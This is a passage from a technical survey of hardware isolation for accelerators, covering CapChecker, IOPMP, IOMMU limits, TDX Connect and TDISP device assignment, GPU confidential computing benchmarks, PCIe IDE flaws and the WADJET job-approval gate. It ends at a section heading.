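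The most precise of these checks is CapChecker, which Cheng and colleagues designed for processors that use CHERI. CHERI replaces an ordinary pointer with a capability, which contains an address, limits on the memory it can reach, and permissions. A hidden tag bit marks a capability as valid, and the processor rejects any capability whose tag is not set. A program can narrow a capability's limits but cannot widen them.

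Ordinary accelerators don't support capabilities, so CapChecker sits between the accelerator and memory and enforces them. Before a job starts, the driver allocates the buffers and copies the capability for each into a table inside CapChecker, using a connection that the accelerator can't access. Each row holds a job number, a buffer number and a capability. When a DMA request arrives, CapChecker finds the matching row and forwards the request only if it is within that capability's limits and permissions. Otherwise it blocks the request and sets a flag, and the driver stops the job, clears its buffers and reports the error.

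CapChecker gets the job number from the connection on which the request arrives, so it can separate two jobs inside one accelerator if they run on functional units with separate connections. The buffer number is harder to establish. If a matrix accelerator has separate memory ports for inputs, weights and results, the port identifies the buffer. Both stray writes then fail, and a write to the job's own weights would fail too, because it would come from the result port.

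For accelerators that send everything through one port, the driver puts the buffer number into the top eight bits of the 64-bit address. An accelerator that calculates addresses from untrusted data could change those bits and reach a different buffer of the same job, but it couldn't reach another job's buffers.

CapChecker also has to protect the processor's own capabilities, which are stored in the same memory. If an accelerator could alter one and leave its tag intact, a program could use the altered capability to reach forbidden memory. CapChecker therefore clears the tag wherever the accelerator writes.

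Cheng and colleagues timed the design in a hardware simulation, with eight copies of an accelerator for each of the 19 programs. Jobs took 1.4% longer on average, and one of the matrix multiplications took 1.14% longer. The largest slowdown was 30%, for a very short job that went from 3,863 to 5,020 cycles. The prototype CapChecker, with a 256-row table, took up about 30,000 lookup tables on an FPGA, around 15% of the system's area. Cheng and colleagues estimate that a CapChecker for a small embedded accelerator would need fewer than 100 lookup tables, because one matrix multiplication uses only three buffers.

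The design excludes GPUs and other accelerators that allocate memory while they run. It also trusts the operating system's kernel and the driver, so it protects against faulty or malicious programs but not against a hostile operating system, the standard attacker in this field. To defend against that attacker, a designer would have to move the driver's work into a security monitor or an enclave. Development continues. *All-Caps!* (Stark, Markettos and Moore, 2026) describes CapChecker as a harness around untrusted devices, within a plan to extend capabilities across a whole chip. *Towards Heterogeneous CHERI Compartmentalization* (Cheng, 2026) again takes the malicious use of accelerators through DMA as the threat.

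| Check | Who sets it | Smallest unit | Capacity | Can it separate two jobs in one device? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOMMU | Operating system or hypervisor | One page, usually 4 KB | No fixed limit | If each job's requests carry a different device number |
| IOPMP | Security monitor | Less than a page | 64 sources; 128 regions at full speed in Feng and colleagues' test | If each job has its own channel |
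| sIOPMP | Security monitor | Less than a page | 63 busy devices and any number of others; over 1,000 regions | If each job has its own channel |
| Granule protection check | Arm's trusted monitor | 4 KB | No fixed limit on granules | No, it separates only the four worlds |
| CapChecker | Trusted driver | One byte | 256 buffers in the prototype | If each job has its own functional unit |

### When the attacker writes the translation table

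A cloud customer may not trust the hypervisor, but the hypervisor normally writes the IOMMU's table on Arm, Intel and AMD servers. Sridhara and colleagues describe how a hostile hypervisor could change the entries of the SMMU, Arm's IOMMU, or give a compromised device access to a victim's pages.

The ACAI system lets confidential virtual machines use accelerators without changing Arm's hardware. It places the shared buffers in normal-world memory, where devices can reach them, and the monitor keeps two granule tables. The table for processor cores reserves the buffers for the realm and root worlds, which keeps the hypervisor out. The table for devices leaves the buffers in the normal world, which by itself would expose them to every device, so ACAI also enforces rules on the SMMU's entries. Each accelerator has one owner, its entries must point to the same physical memory as the owner's,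 and no two accelerators' buffers may overlap.

On a simulator, ACAI's average overhead was 0.7 times native execution, compared with 49 times for keeping the buffers in unprotected memory and encrypting them in software. In *PORTAL*, Sang, Lee and colleagues also argue against using memory encryption to protect device traffic on phones, because it reduces performance and uses more power. ACAI's figures are estimates, since no processors with the necessary features were in production when Sridhara and colleagues tested it. ACAI also gives a whole device to one virtual machine, and Sridhara and colleagues leave sharing to future work.

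*Building Confidential Accelerator Computing Environment for Arm CCA* (2025) criticises an earlier design for accelerators under Arm's architecture because it requires substantial changes to the hypervisor and adds the accelerator's large software stack to the trusted computing base. Both points apply to ACAI, which modifies the hypervisor and trusts the drivers inside the virtual machine.

A second remedy leaves translation to the hypervisor but adds a check that the hypervisor can't change. AMD's page-ownership check works this way, and Feng and colleagues propose the same arrangement with sIOPMP. A false translation can then send a request only to memory that the monitor has already opened to the device. However, the check doesn't stop the hypervisor from swapping two of the enclave's own buffers, so that the accelerator reads one job's inputs in place of another's. ACAI prevents this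 by requiring the owner's and the accelerator's entries to agree.

The monitor also has to take control before an attacker can misconfigure the machine. Schneider and colleagues describe an attacker who controls start-up and can set the memory and bus configuration wrongly before any enclave exists. Most of the designs they surveyed start from trusted code at reset. Some Intel and AMD systems instead use special instructions that suspend other software and disable all devices before loading the trusted code. Once that code has loaded, IOPMP's lock bit for each source can prevent further changes to the list of memory domains assigned to that source.

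### Permissions that outlast the job

When a job ends, the driver removes its pages from the IOMMU's table. The IOMMU's cache, the IOTLB, may still hold copies of the old entries, and until it drops them the accelerator can reach memory that might already belong to another job. In the strict setting, Linux clears the cached copies at every removal. Clearing an entry can take up to a millisecond because the IOMMU handles these commands through a queue. In the deferred setting, Linux collects removals and clears them in batches, which is faster but leaves the old pages reachable until the batch is cleared.

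Some designs avoid the problem by giving each device a permanent set of buffers, so pages are never removed. Some of these designs copy data into and out of the buffers. Feng and colleagues report that these permanent-buffer designs perform better than the strict setting but are less flexible and depend on a large amount of trusted kernel code.

Region registers have no cached copies to clear, so a change takes effect as soon as the monitor writes it. Changing several regions takes several writes, and between them the device might have access to both the old memory and the new. sIOPMP therefore blocks the device's requests during the change and accounts for any that are still inside the checker. Blocking takes 35 processor cycles, and changing each region takes 14 more. In the test, replacing 64 regions took 909 cycles, less than a third of a microsecond at the simulated speed of 3.2 GHz.

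The IOMMU and sIOPMP can also work together. The IOMMU translates addresses and clears its cache in batches, while sIOPMP withdraws permission immediately, so an old translation left in the cache leads to an address that the device may no longer use. Feng and colleagues found that this performed about as well as the deferred setting and 19% better than the IOMMU alone. Their result is a projection from an Intel machine on which they added sIOPMP's expected delays in software.

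The strict setting is the sensible choice for accelerator jobs with long-lived buffers, even without new hardware. These jobs rarely remove memory mappings, so it adds little delay overall to wait for the IOMMU to confirm that it has cleared the entries before giving the memory to anyone else. CapChecker needs a similar sequence. Its driver removes the job's capabilities and clears the accelerator's address registers before it releases the functional unit, so the next job doesn't inherit them.

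### Neighbours on the same page

When permissions cover whole pages of memory, a device given access to a page can reach everything on it. The best-known demonstration is Thunderclap, published in 2019 and led by Markettos, who later worked on CapChecker. His group programmed an FPGA to act as a working network card and connected it to computers running macOS, FreeBSD and Linux with the IOMMU in use. The pages these systems let the card access for network packets also contained other data, including some kernel structures. The fake card could read private network traffic and take control of the kernel. Windows used the IOMMU only in limited cases at the time, so it was vulnerable even without this flaw. Feng and colleagues cite Thunderclap as evidence that the IOMMU's complexity creates weaknesses, and point to the descriptor ring, a list in shared memory that the driver and the card use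 to exchange buffers.

In response to this kind of attack, Windows 10 began in 2018 to use the IOMMU to restrict external Thunderbolt devices' access to memory, on machines with suitable firmware. Linux did the same in version 5.0 the following year. These changes blocked the simplest attack, in which no IOMMU restricts the device. But the IOMMU still grants access to whole pages, so a driver that puts a device's buffer on the same page as sensitive data exposes that data.

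The software remedy is to give each buffer its own pages and leave the rest of the last page empty. For the matrix job, the inputs and the result then take one page each and the weights take 64, so the IOMMU needs 66 entries. CapChecker needs three, because it uses one row per buffer regardless of size. Larger pages reduce the number of entries but leave more memory empty after a small buffer. For an accelerator that mostly handles large matrices, the wasted memory matters little. Network packets are often much smaller than a page, and operating systems have to copy them first to isolate them this way.

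### Devices that translate addresses themselves

PCI Express has an optional feature, address translation services, that lets a device request a translation from the IOMMU and store it. The device then marks later requests as already translated, and a conventional IOMMU lets them through without checking the address. This saves time for devices that use a lot of memory. But a malicious device can put any physical address in a request and mark it as translated. A non-malicious device can also cause harm if it keeps an old translation after the operating system has withdrawn the page. Linux stopped enabling the feature for untrusted devices in version 5.0, after Thunderclap showed that the feature could be used to bypass the IOMMU completely.

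Arm's requirement that an accelerator perform its own granule check likewise depends on the device. Sridhara and colleagues say that bus-level protection works for such accelerators only if all of the device's accesses pass through the bus and the device enforces its own access control. A chip designer who built and tested the accelerator may be willing to assume this, but the assumption is much weaker for a device from another supplier. Feng and colleagues assume that any device outside the main chip may be compromised, and they put the check on the processor's side of the connection, where the device can't alter it.

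A check on the final physical address also catches requests that a device has falsely marked as translated. But it can't correct a mistake inside the device. If an accelerator runs two jobs, translates their addresses with its own page tables, and sends all requests under one identifier, the check can only confirm that an address belongs to one of the two jobs. Keeping the jobs apart requires trusted logic in the accelerator or a rule that it runs only one job at a time.

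### Traffic between devices

A memory filter can block only the requests that pass through it. Many chips let one device send requests directly to another, for example so that a camera can deliver images to an accelerator without storing them in main memory first. If the only filter is in front of main memory, this traffic bypasses it. An accelerator could then write to a second accelerator's control registers and start a job there, even though no program had permission to start it. The second accelerator might also be able to reach memory that the first can't.

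The location of the filter therefore matters as much as its precision. CapChecker, as tested, sits between the accelerators and the memory controller, so it checks traffic between devices only if that traffic has no other route. sIOPMP intercepts requests before they reach the main bus, and a designer can use one central checker or one for each device. A central checker saves logic but misses traffic between devices that sit behind it, while a checker at each device's port covers every outgoing request. Control registers have bus addresses too, so the monitor can leave them out of the permitted regions, or include those of one particular device when two accelerators need to work together.

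Feng and colleagues note that CXL, a newer standard for linking processors, devices and memory, lets devices use a shared pool of memory without notifying the host processor. On a server with several accelerator cards, a PCI Express switch can also pass a request straight from one card to another. The IOMMU, at the processor's end of the link, can check such a request only if the switch is configured to send it there first.

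## Extending the binding across a PCI Express link

CURE's four-bit identifier travels on extra wires beside the address and data, which a PCI Express link doesn't have. The link carries each request as a packet in a fixed format, and the only identity in an ordinary packet is a 16-bit requester number that gives the device's position in the PCI Express hierarchy. The host's software sets up that numbering. Unless a switch or port checks the number, a malicious card can use another card's number, and so can someone who has inserted hardware between a card and its socket.

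The card is also a computer, usually made by a different company than the processor, with its own firmware and memory. The host's filters cannot inspect what happens inside it, so the host has to verify what the card is before trusting it, and the card has to do part of the enforcement.

Data-centre designs use cryptographic keys to extend the binding across a PCI Express link. The host accepts a packet as the accelerator's because only the accelerator and the host's trusted hardware hold the key that protects it. One bit in each protected packet, called the T bit, marks traffic that belongs to a confidential virtual machine, much as TrustZone's bit marks secure traffic on a chip. The requester number identifies the virtual machine, and an attacker without the key cannot forge that number.

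### Assigning a card to a virtual machine

SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model) authenticates the card, IDE (Integrity and Data Encryption) protects the link, and TDISP (TEE Device Interface Security Protocol) controls the assignment. Intel's architecture specification for TDX Connect (2023) describes how these three standards fit together. TDX Connect adds devices to TDX, Intel's technology for confidential virtual machines. The host has a trusted component that does the same job as CURE's security monitor, and the card has a counterpart called the device security manager. The hypervisor still configures the machine and carries messages between these two components, but neither trusts it.

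To authenticate the card, the monitor requests its certificates and sends a fresh random number, which the card signs with a private key. The manufacturer's signature on the certificates shows that this key belongs to a genuine part. The card also signs measurements, which are fingerprints of its firmware and settings. The hypervisor can delay or discard these messages, but it cannot produce the signatures, so it cannot pass off a software imitation as a real accelerator. After the exchange, the monitor and the card share secret keys, but ordinary traffic on the link is still unprotected.

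The monitor uses the SPDM session to give the card its IDE keys. Hardware at each end of the link then encrypts packet contents and adds a check value that exposes changes and replays. IDE can work hop by hop, with each switch decrypting and re-encrypting the packets, or end to end through the switches. TDX Connect uses the end-to-end form, called a selective stream, so the switches never hold the keys. In its basic form, IDE leaves packet headers readable because switches use the addresses to route packets. Someone who taps the link can therefore still see where requests go and how large they are, but not the weights or results. Encryption also does not stop a hypervisor from changing the card's settings through the normal configuration registers.

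TDISP assigns a card to virtual machines in units called device interfaces. An interface can be the whole card or one of several virtual devices that the card presents, and it belongs to one virtual machine at a time. The hypervisor first configures the interface, including the address range of its registers. The monitor then sends a lock request. The device security manager checks the settings, begins guarding them against changes and returns a random number. Without the lock, the hypervisor could show the virtual machine a safe configuration and change it after the inspection. For example, it could move the accelerator's register range so that the write meant for the start bit landed on another register.

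The virtual machine now collects the card's certificates and measurements, along with an interface report that lists the register ranges and enabled features, and checks them against what its owner expects. A genuine card can fail this check because it runs old firmware with a known flaw, or because the hypervisor has mapped its registers in the wrong place. The virtual machine decides whether to trust the card, and Intel's design lets each virtual machine make that choice for itself.

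*Start the interface and allow DMA.* If the virtual machine accepts, the monitor maps the accelerator's registers into the machine's private address space and allows the interface's DMA requests to reach the machine's private memory. It also sends the card a start request containing the random number from the lock reply. If anything has unlocked and relocked the interface since then, the number no longer matches and the card does not start. This prevents the hypervisor from getting approval for one configuration and using it for another.

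The accelerator can now fetch inputs and weights directly from the virtual machine's private memory, and the IOMMU still limits it to that memory. As on a single chip, none of this checks the job itself.

### What unlocks the device again

The monitor normally unlocks the interface by sending a stop request. A full reset of the card also unlocks it. If somebody changes a locked setting, or the encrypted stream fails, the interface enters an error state and stops handling the virtual machine's data. Before the interface can resume, the monitor has to stop it, lock it again, and give the virtual machine a new report to check.

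The code in *Linux kernel mirror (for testing)* has one pair of operations to set up and tear down the secure link to a card, and a separate pair to bind an interface to a virtual machine and unbind it. The link can therefore stay encrypted while interfaces move from one virtual machine to another.

The hypervisor can force an unlock at any time, for instance by resetting the card. This ends the customer's job but should not expose the customer's data. The old owner's data must be erased before the next owner gets the interface, and requests already in transit must not arrive after the interface changes hands.

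### Intel, AMD and Arm

All three companies follow TDISP, so the same card should in principle work with each. Their implementations differ mainly in which component acts as the security monitor and which controls address translation. Compatibility still needs checking in practice, and *TEE-IO Device Validation Utility* tests whether a card's SPDM, IDE and TDISP work with Intel's side of the connection.

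Intel's monitor is the TDX module, which runs on the main processor in a mode that the hypervisor cannot enter. Without TDX Connect, the hardware bars every device from private memory. TDX Connect has the module manage the translation tables for trusted DMA. The 2023 specification covers separate PCI Express cards on some of the processor's ports, but not accelerators built into the processor package or advanced PCI Express and CXL features. Intel issued a newer edition in June 2025.

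AMD's version, SEV-TIO, uses firmware on a small secure processor beside the main cores as its monitor. The hypervisor still writes the IOMMU's tables, subject to the page-ownership check described earlier. Under SEV-TIO, that check can let an interface access a page if the page's owner has accepted the interface.

Arm's device-assignment extension has the realm management monitor control a separate set of SMMU tables for assigned devices. The monitor is the trusted software that already isolates confidential virtual machines from one another. By default, Arm treats all device traffic as coming from outside. The extension changes this, but it is optional, so a customer has to check whether a particular chip includes it.

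Processor support for TDX Connect arrived well before the software. Intel told data-centre customers in an article that Xeon 6 processors supported it, but that operating systems and devices would probably not be ready until later in 2025. In a security advisory that December, Intel (2025) still described the first production release as "expected", with version 2.1 of the TDX module.

Linux gained PCI Express link encryption in version 6.19, which came out on 8 February 2026 according to Kernel Newbies' *Linux 6.19 was released on Sunday, 8 February 2026* (2026). That covers only part of the sequence. Kardashevskiy (2026), in *[PATCH kernel 0/9] PCI/TSM*, lists four phases that the developers planned together with Intel, Arm and RISC-V engineers:

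1. link encryption, on the host only;
2. locking and accepting an interface;
3. protected register access and DMA;
4. device attestation, with certificates and measurements.

His patches for AMD, posted on 25 February 2026, belong to the second phase. Intel's were at an earlier stage. Xu (2026), in *[PATCH v2 00/31] PCI/TSM*, posted a series in March that implements only link encryption, a prerequisite for assigning devices, and called his target of Linux 7.1 "quite aggressive". Gao (2026), in *[tip*, records that the maintainers merged preparatory work into their TDX development branch on 3 June. Arm's code was being adapted to the same framework.

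| | Intel TDX Connect | AMD SEV-TIO | Arm device assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security monitor | TDX module on the main processor | Firmware on a secure processor | Realm management monitor on the main processor |
| Who writes the DMA translation | TDX module | Hypervisor, subject to the page-ownership check | Realm management monitor |
| Hardware | Xeon 6 | EPYC 9005 | Depends on the chip maker |
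| Linux by mid-2026 | Link-encryption patches posted; groundwork merged in June | Link encryption in 6.19; lock-and-accept patches posted | In development |

The phases of Linux support put attestation last, although attestation comes before DMA when a device is assigned. A kernel with only the first phase can encrypt the link, but no virtual machine has inspected the card at the other end. "Supports PCIe link encryption" is therefore a much weaker claim than "supports device assignment". Cloud providers can run their own patched kernels, so some may offer more than the standard kernel.

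### Staging buffers in NVIDIA's H100

NVIDIA released the H100, the first commercial GPU with confidential computing, before these standards reached processors. It works with confidential virtual machines that block devices from private memory. NVIDIA has published little about the internals. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed them by adding monitoring code to NVIDIA's open-source drivers, intercepting calls from the closed software, and comparing the results with NVIDIA's patents.

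The hypervisor assigns the whole GPU to one virtual machine. The driver inside that machine opens an SPDM session with a controller on the GPU to establish a master secret. The driver and controller then use the secret to derive separate keys for the different kinds of traffic.

To send a weight matrix, the driver encrypts it and places the result in a staging buffer, an area of ordinary memory that the hypervisor and devices can read. The GPU fetches the encrypted copy by DMA. A security processor on the GPU can then decrypt and check it, and the decrypted data goes into a protected region of the GPU's memory. Results return by the reverse process. The GPU has to hold the data unencrypted while it computes, so NVIDIA relies on the difficulty of probing memory inside the GPU's package.

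These keys also protect commands, which gives the virtual machine exclusive use of the GPU. The hypervisor can reach the link and place data in the staging buffer, but it cannot produce a command that the GPU will accept as coming from the virtual machine. A firewall on the GPU also blocks outside access to many of the control registers. The setting that turns confidential mode on or off takes effect only at the next GPU reset, so the hypervisor cannot switch protection off in the middle of a job.

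The method is slow because software on the main processor encrypts the data and makes extra copies of it, while IDE would do the same work in hardware on the link. Gu and colleagues also point out that the GPU's traffic follows several paths, each with its own format and protection, which gives attackers more places to look for mistakes.

### What changed with Blackwell

NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, the generation after Hopper, encrypt traffic over NVLink, the direct connection between GPUs. A confidential virtual machine can therefore use several GPUs without exposing the data they exchange. According to Intel's article, NVIDIA also planned to support direct device assignment on Blackwell.

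*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports tests run in June 2026 on a server with eight B200 GPUs and an Intel Xeon 6 processor. The server did not yet use TDX Connect, and its driver still moved data through encrypted staging buffers. It ran version 2.0.14 of the TDX module, while Intel expected TDX Connect to enter production in version 2.1.

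Asad and Grunseid ran each workload with confidential computing on and off, using the same machine and disks. Large transfers to the GPU reached about 10 gigabytes per second, and adding processor threads did not help because each GPU's encryption runs on one core. Transfers of 256 KB, the size of the weight matrix in the running example, reached 4.93 gigabytes per second, so sending the matrix takes about 53 microseconds. That delay is small compared with the hours the weights stay on the GPU.

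Submitting work to the GPU is a bigger problem. In confidential mode, each submission took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45, because the command passes through an encrypted channel. El-Hadedy's test model sends 210 multiplications per run. If a program submitted each one separately to a B200, the delay would add about 2.6 milliseconds per run. A CUDA graph, which records a sequence of GPU operations and submits them together, avoids most of this delay. In a synthetic test with about 181 submissions per step, confidential mode made each step 2.41 times as long without a graph and 1.04 times as long with one.

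Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *ENCLAVEX*, tested the H200, a Hopper GPU, and found much higher costs.

| Workload | GPUs | Reported overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Serving MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion parameters, mostly generating text | 4 × B200 | About 1.5% |
| The same model | 8 × B200 | 2.8% and 3.6% in two sets of runs |
| Serving on one GPU, with CUDA graphs and patched software | 1 × B200 | Under 1% |
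| Serving on one GPU, with standard software and no graphs | 1 × B200 | 35% to 39% |
| Training in 16-bit precision | 8 × B200 | 10% to 13% |
| Serving Llama 3.1 8B, 128 tokens in and out, one request at a time | 1 × H200 | 62.8% |
| The same model, 64 requests at a time | 1 × H200 | 35.0% |

Schambach and colleagues report the H200 figures as throughput overhead, but the time between tokens rose by only 73.9% and 35.2% in the same two cases. Those increases correspond to throughput losses of roughly 43% and 26%, so the first row probably overstates the loss.

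The remaining gap between the two studies is weak evidence that Blackwell is better. Small models that answer a few short requests do little computing per submission, so fixed delays dominate, and the standard software on a B200 lost about as much speed as the H200 did with large batches. The results suggest that confidential computing can slow well-tuned serving by a few per cent and carelessly configured serving by a third or more. Training still has a high overhead because the GPUs constantly exchange encrypted data. Both studies have authors at companies with a commercial interest in confidential computing, and Asad and Grunseid measured only speed and assumed that the protection works.

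NVIDIA announced in January 2026 that Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, would extend confidential computing to a full rack, covering its processors, GPUs and NVLink connections.

### Protecting accelerators that were not built for this

Most accelerators already in data centres have no confidential mode. Researchers have tried to protect them by changing other parts of the system, and their designs differ in which parts they change.

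HIX, which Jang and colleagues published in 2019, changes the processor's side of the link. It moves the GPU driver out of the operating system and into an enclave, and modifies the hardware so that only this enclave can reach the GPU's registers. It also freezes the routing settings at the processor's end of PCI Express, so the operating system cannot redirect the driver's commands to another device. Programs send encrypted data to the GPU through the driver's enclave. On an emulated processor with a real GPU, HIX slowed a standard set of GPU programs by 26% on average. Gu and colleagues note that HIX does not protect against hardware attacks on the link or on the GPU's memory. It therefore defends against a hostile operating system, but not against the cloud operator's staff.

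ACAI, the Arm design from the previous section, changes only software. Sridhara and colleagues compared it with encryption in software, the approach behind staging buffers. By their count, software encryption needs three copies of the data and four rounds of encryption or decryption for each transfer, while ACAI needs one copy and two rounds, which hardware performs at full speed. On an older Arm board, they estimated that software encryption would add 80 times as much overhead as ACAI. But ACAI relies on the card to support PCI Express's own mechanisms for authenticating the device and encrypting the link, so an old card without IDE would remain exposed to somebody who taps the wires.

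ccAI puts the protection in a separate piece of hardware between the card and the link. This filter examines the PCI Express packets on their way to an unmodified accelerator. It blocks those that do not come from the authorised virtual machine, decrypts the data in those that do, and encrypts the results on their way back. The accelerator needs no confidential mode because it only ever sees ordinary traffic. The wiring between the filter and the card carries plain data, however, so the two have to sit inside the same physical protection.

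Dhar, Sridhara and colleagues, in *Confidential Computing with Heterogeneous Devices at Cloud-Scale*, apply the idea to whole racks. They assume that an attacker can plug in malicious devices, probe the buses and alter all network traffic, and that link encryption and device certificates therefore can't be trusted. They propose putting a security controller in each rack and connecting the unprotected accelerators behind it in a secure physical enclosure. The controller attests the configuration of these machines, gives each customer an encrypted channel, and filters traffic so that customers can't reach one another's devices. It also checks the cloud operator's resource assignments, because an operator could otherwise map two customers to the same memory.

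An earlier rack-level design, HETEE, sends all traffic through its controller and trusts the operating system on the machines that drive the GPUs. Dhar and colleagues report that HETEE more than doubled the running time of one image-recognition network. In their own design, machines with a confidential mode communicate directly, and the controller handles only traffic to machines without that mode. This design added an average overhead of 1.5% to 5% across AI, database and file-system workloads. They estimate that one controller could serve up to 2,236 neural processors running an image-recognition model, or 117 solid-state drives under a storage benchmark. The circuit takes up 0.46 square millimetres in an older 28-nanometre process.

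These results are the most attractive of the group for an operator with many old accelerators, but they come from a laid-out circuit design rather than a controller in service. The design also relies on the enclosure for security, because the accelerators inside have no defence of their own if somebody opens it undetected.

### Links between accelerators

TDISP governs a card's PCI Express interface but not a second connection such as NVLink, which the vendor has to protect separately. If a job runs on eight GPUs and the virtual machine has verified only seven, the eighth can receive weights and partial results over NVLink without accessing the host's memory. The binding therefore has to cover every GPU in the group.

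Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode on Blackwell also disables a feature that lets the switches between GPUs send one message to many receivers, so programs that rely on it have to use a slower method. The delay for each submission grew from about 12 microseconds on one GPU to about 31 in a group of eight. They did not measure traffic between servers, which they expect to be harder to protect. Large training runs depend heavily on this traffic, so their figure of 10% to 13% applies only to training within one machine.

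Direct traffic between PCI Express cards raises a similar problem, because an encrypted stream from each card to the processor does not give the cards a shared key. Unless the hardware supports a protected stream between them, they have to exchange data through the host's memory, which is slower but keeps the IOMMU in the path.

### Firmware on the card

The whole sequence depends on the device security manager, which is software from the card's maker. If its firmware ignores a lock or reports false settings, the host has no independent way to find out. An H100 has at least three controllers with security duties, and much of their firmware is closed. Gu and colleagues found that a public talk by NVIDIA and the company's patents disagree about which controller sets up confidential mode and handles attestation. They consider the difference harmless because both controllers are inside the trusted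 boundary, but it shows that outsiders can confirm little about the design.

Measurements show that the card runs a version its maker signed and approved, and they let a customer reject a version with known flaws, but they cannot show that the approved version is correct. For NVIDIA's GPUs, NVIDIA also supplies the expected values. A customer who uses a confidential GPU therefore trusts two manufacturers, the processor's and the GPU's, while a customer of an ordinary confidential virtual machine trusts only the processor's.

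The driver runs inside the virtual machine, on the other side of the link from the GPU, and has full power to configure the GPU. Gu and colleagues point out that anyone who breaks into the virtual machine also controls the GPU, however well the link is protected.

### Routing that the host controls

The hypervisor still assigns bus numbers, sets address ranges and configures the switches, so it decides whether traffic between cards passes through the IOMMU.

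Encryption limits what the hypervisor can gain by misrouting packets. If it diverts a protected packet to the wrong card, that card lacks the key to read it. A locked interface rejects another card's packet because it lacks the right protection. HIX had to freeze the routing settings because its link was not encrypted. With IDE and TDISP, the hypervisor can keep control of most routing without being able to read or forge the traffic.

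It can still cause delays, drop packets and cut off the device. It can also see the timing and size of transfers, which may reveal something about the model or the length of a customer's requests.

### Flaws in the link-encryption standard

These arguments assume that IDE and TDISP work as intended. On 9 December 2025, CERT/CC's *Vulnerabilities identified in PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protocol specification* (2025) disclosed three flaws that four Intel employees had found. The flaws are in the specifications, so a manufacturer could follow them and still build a vulnerable product.

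The first, Forbidden IDE Reordering, lets packets arrive in a different order without the receiver detecting it. Intel explains that a read can overtake a write that should have come first. An accelerator could then start processing old data even though every packet is genuine.

PCI Express uses tags to match replies to requests. In Completion Timeout Redirection, a request times out and its tag is reused too soon, so a late reply can match the wrong request. AMD's *PCIe Specification Issues* (2025) warns that the data may then reach the wrong security context, meaning a different owner's protected session.

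The third flaw, Delayed Posted Redirection, arises when a device is reassigned. A write from the previous owner's session can still be in transit when the new session begins, and the receiver may process it as part of the new session. This breaks exclusive assignment, because the old job affects memory that now belongs to someone else.

CERT/CC lists Intel and AMD as affected. Intel names Xeon 6 processors, while AMD says its EPYC 9005 series may be affected. NVIDIA, Dell and two other companies reported that they were not affected. The status of the remaining 19 organisations, including Arm, Microsoft, Google and Amazon, was unknown at publication. Systems that still encrypt data in software before it reaches the link do not depend on IDE to keep it secret, so the flaws matter most for the newer method of direct assignment.

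Both manufacturers rate the flaws as low severity, at 1.8 out of 10, partly because an attack is complex and has limited direct effects. The score is also low because an attacker needs privileged access to the machine, but confidential computing is meant to protect against privileged software. The score therefore somewhat understates the risk to a cloud customer.

PCI-SIG, the consortium responsible for PCI Express, has drafted a change to the standard, which Intel calls IDE Escort, to correct the ordering problem. The change will be part of versions 6.5 and 7.1, and manufacturers can also apply it to version 5 products. New guidance on implementing the existing rules addresses the other two flaws, but manufacturers have to turn it into firmware or hardware updates. Intel also recommends moving to the first production release of TDX Connect as an extra defence against Delayed Posted Redirection.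 CERT/CC warns that operating systems and applications may not be able to detect these faults, because IDE works at a lower level. A customer therefore has to check the measured firmware versions of the card and processor to learn whether the repair is in place.

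## Checking that the job itself was approved

A bus filter can verify that a register write came from the right enclave, and link encryption can verify that a command came from the right virtual machine. Neither detects an altered or repeated job sent by the permitted software, which could result from a driver bug, a faulty update or an attacker who has taken over the software. Memory limits catch only changes that make a job access memory outside its allowed range.

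El-Hadedy designed WADJET for this case. It is a small gate circuit on the same FPGA as the accelerator, and it releases only jobs that a separate authority has approved.

### Three conditions

El-Hadedy calls the goal job-atomic release. The hardware makes one decision about the whole job, before any of its register writes, and releases the job at most once. This requires three things:

1. The gate is the processor's only route to the accelerator's registers.
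2. No part of a job reaches the accelerator until the gate has verified all of it.
3. The gate marks an approval as used before it starts to release the job.

If software had another route to the registers, it could bypass the gate. If the gate passed writes on as it checked them, a job that failed halfway would leave its first settings in the registers. And if the gate recorded an approval only after releasing the job, software that interrupted the release could submit the same job again. Access filters such as AKER and CURE can block other routes to the registers, but they check each access separately and keep no record of past jobs.

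In the test system, the wiring makes the gate the processor's only route to the accelerator's registers. The processor can reach only one 4 KB block of addresses in the FPGA logic, and that block belongs to the gate. The registers have addresses only on a separate bus that only the gate can write to. The accelerator's DMA ports still connect directly to memory, so the matrices never pass through the gate.

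### From sealed job to start bit

The authority runs on a separate board and shares a secret 128-bit key with the gate. The processor's ordinary software doesn't have the key. To approve the matrix job, the authority seals the list of 12 register writes with Ascon-AEAD128, a cipher that the US standards institute NIST chose for small devices. Sealing encrypts the list's 96 bytes and produces a tag, a check value that only a holder of the key can compute. The tag covers every register address and value, their order, and a sequence number that increases with each job.

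The cipher also needs a nonce, a value that must never be used twice with the same key. Half of the nonce is the sequence number, and the other half is a session number that changes at every trusted restart.

Untrusted software carries the sealed job to the gate, which then takes these steps:

1. It confirms that its key is locked and that the request has the right form.
2. It decrypts the job into a quarantine buffer.
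3. It checks the tag, and discards the job if the tag doesn't match.
4. It checks that the two copies of the sequence number agree and that the number is higher than any it has accepted.
5. It stores this number as the highest accepted.
6. It confirms that the number of decrypted writes matches the declared length.
7. It performs the 12 writes one at a time, with the start bit last.

The quarantine is necessary because Ascon produces decrypted data before it has finished checking the tag. If that data went straight to the registers, a forged job could configure the accelerator before the check failed. The gate has no direct wire from the cipher to the accelerator. It also ignores changes to the submitted job while it works, so software can't swap the job after the check.

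Suppose the accelerator returns a bus error on the eighth write. The gate stops, leaving seven values in the registers, but nothing runs because the start bit is written last. Software can't retry the job because the gate has already used up the job's number, so the authority has to issue a new approval.

### Replay, restarts and old approvals

One 64-bit register is enough to prevent replay, since the stored number only increases. If the authority has approved jobs 41, 42 and 43 and software submits 43 first, the gate releases it and rejects the other two from then on. Software can therefore waste approvals but not reuse them. A system that had to accept jobs out of order would need to store a window of recent numbers, and each independent stream of jobs would need its own register.

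A reset returns the register to zero, which would make every old job look new. Trusted start-up software must therefore load a fresh key after each reset, so that jobs from an earlier session fail the tag check. El-Hadedy tested this by restarting the gate and presenting a job captured before the restart, and the gate rejected it.

The gate has no clock, so an approval lasts until the gate accepts a newer job or restarts with a new key. Software could hold an approved job for hours and run it after the data in memory has changed. To make approvals expire, an authority would have to add a trusted timer or force a restart.

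### Mixing two approved jobs

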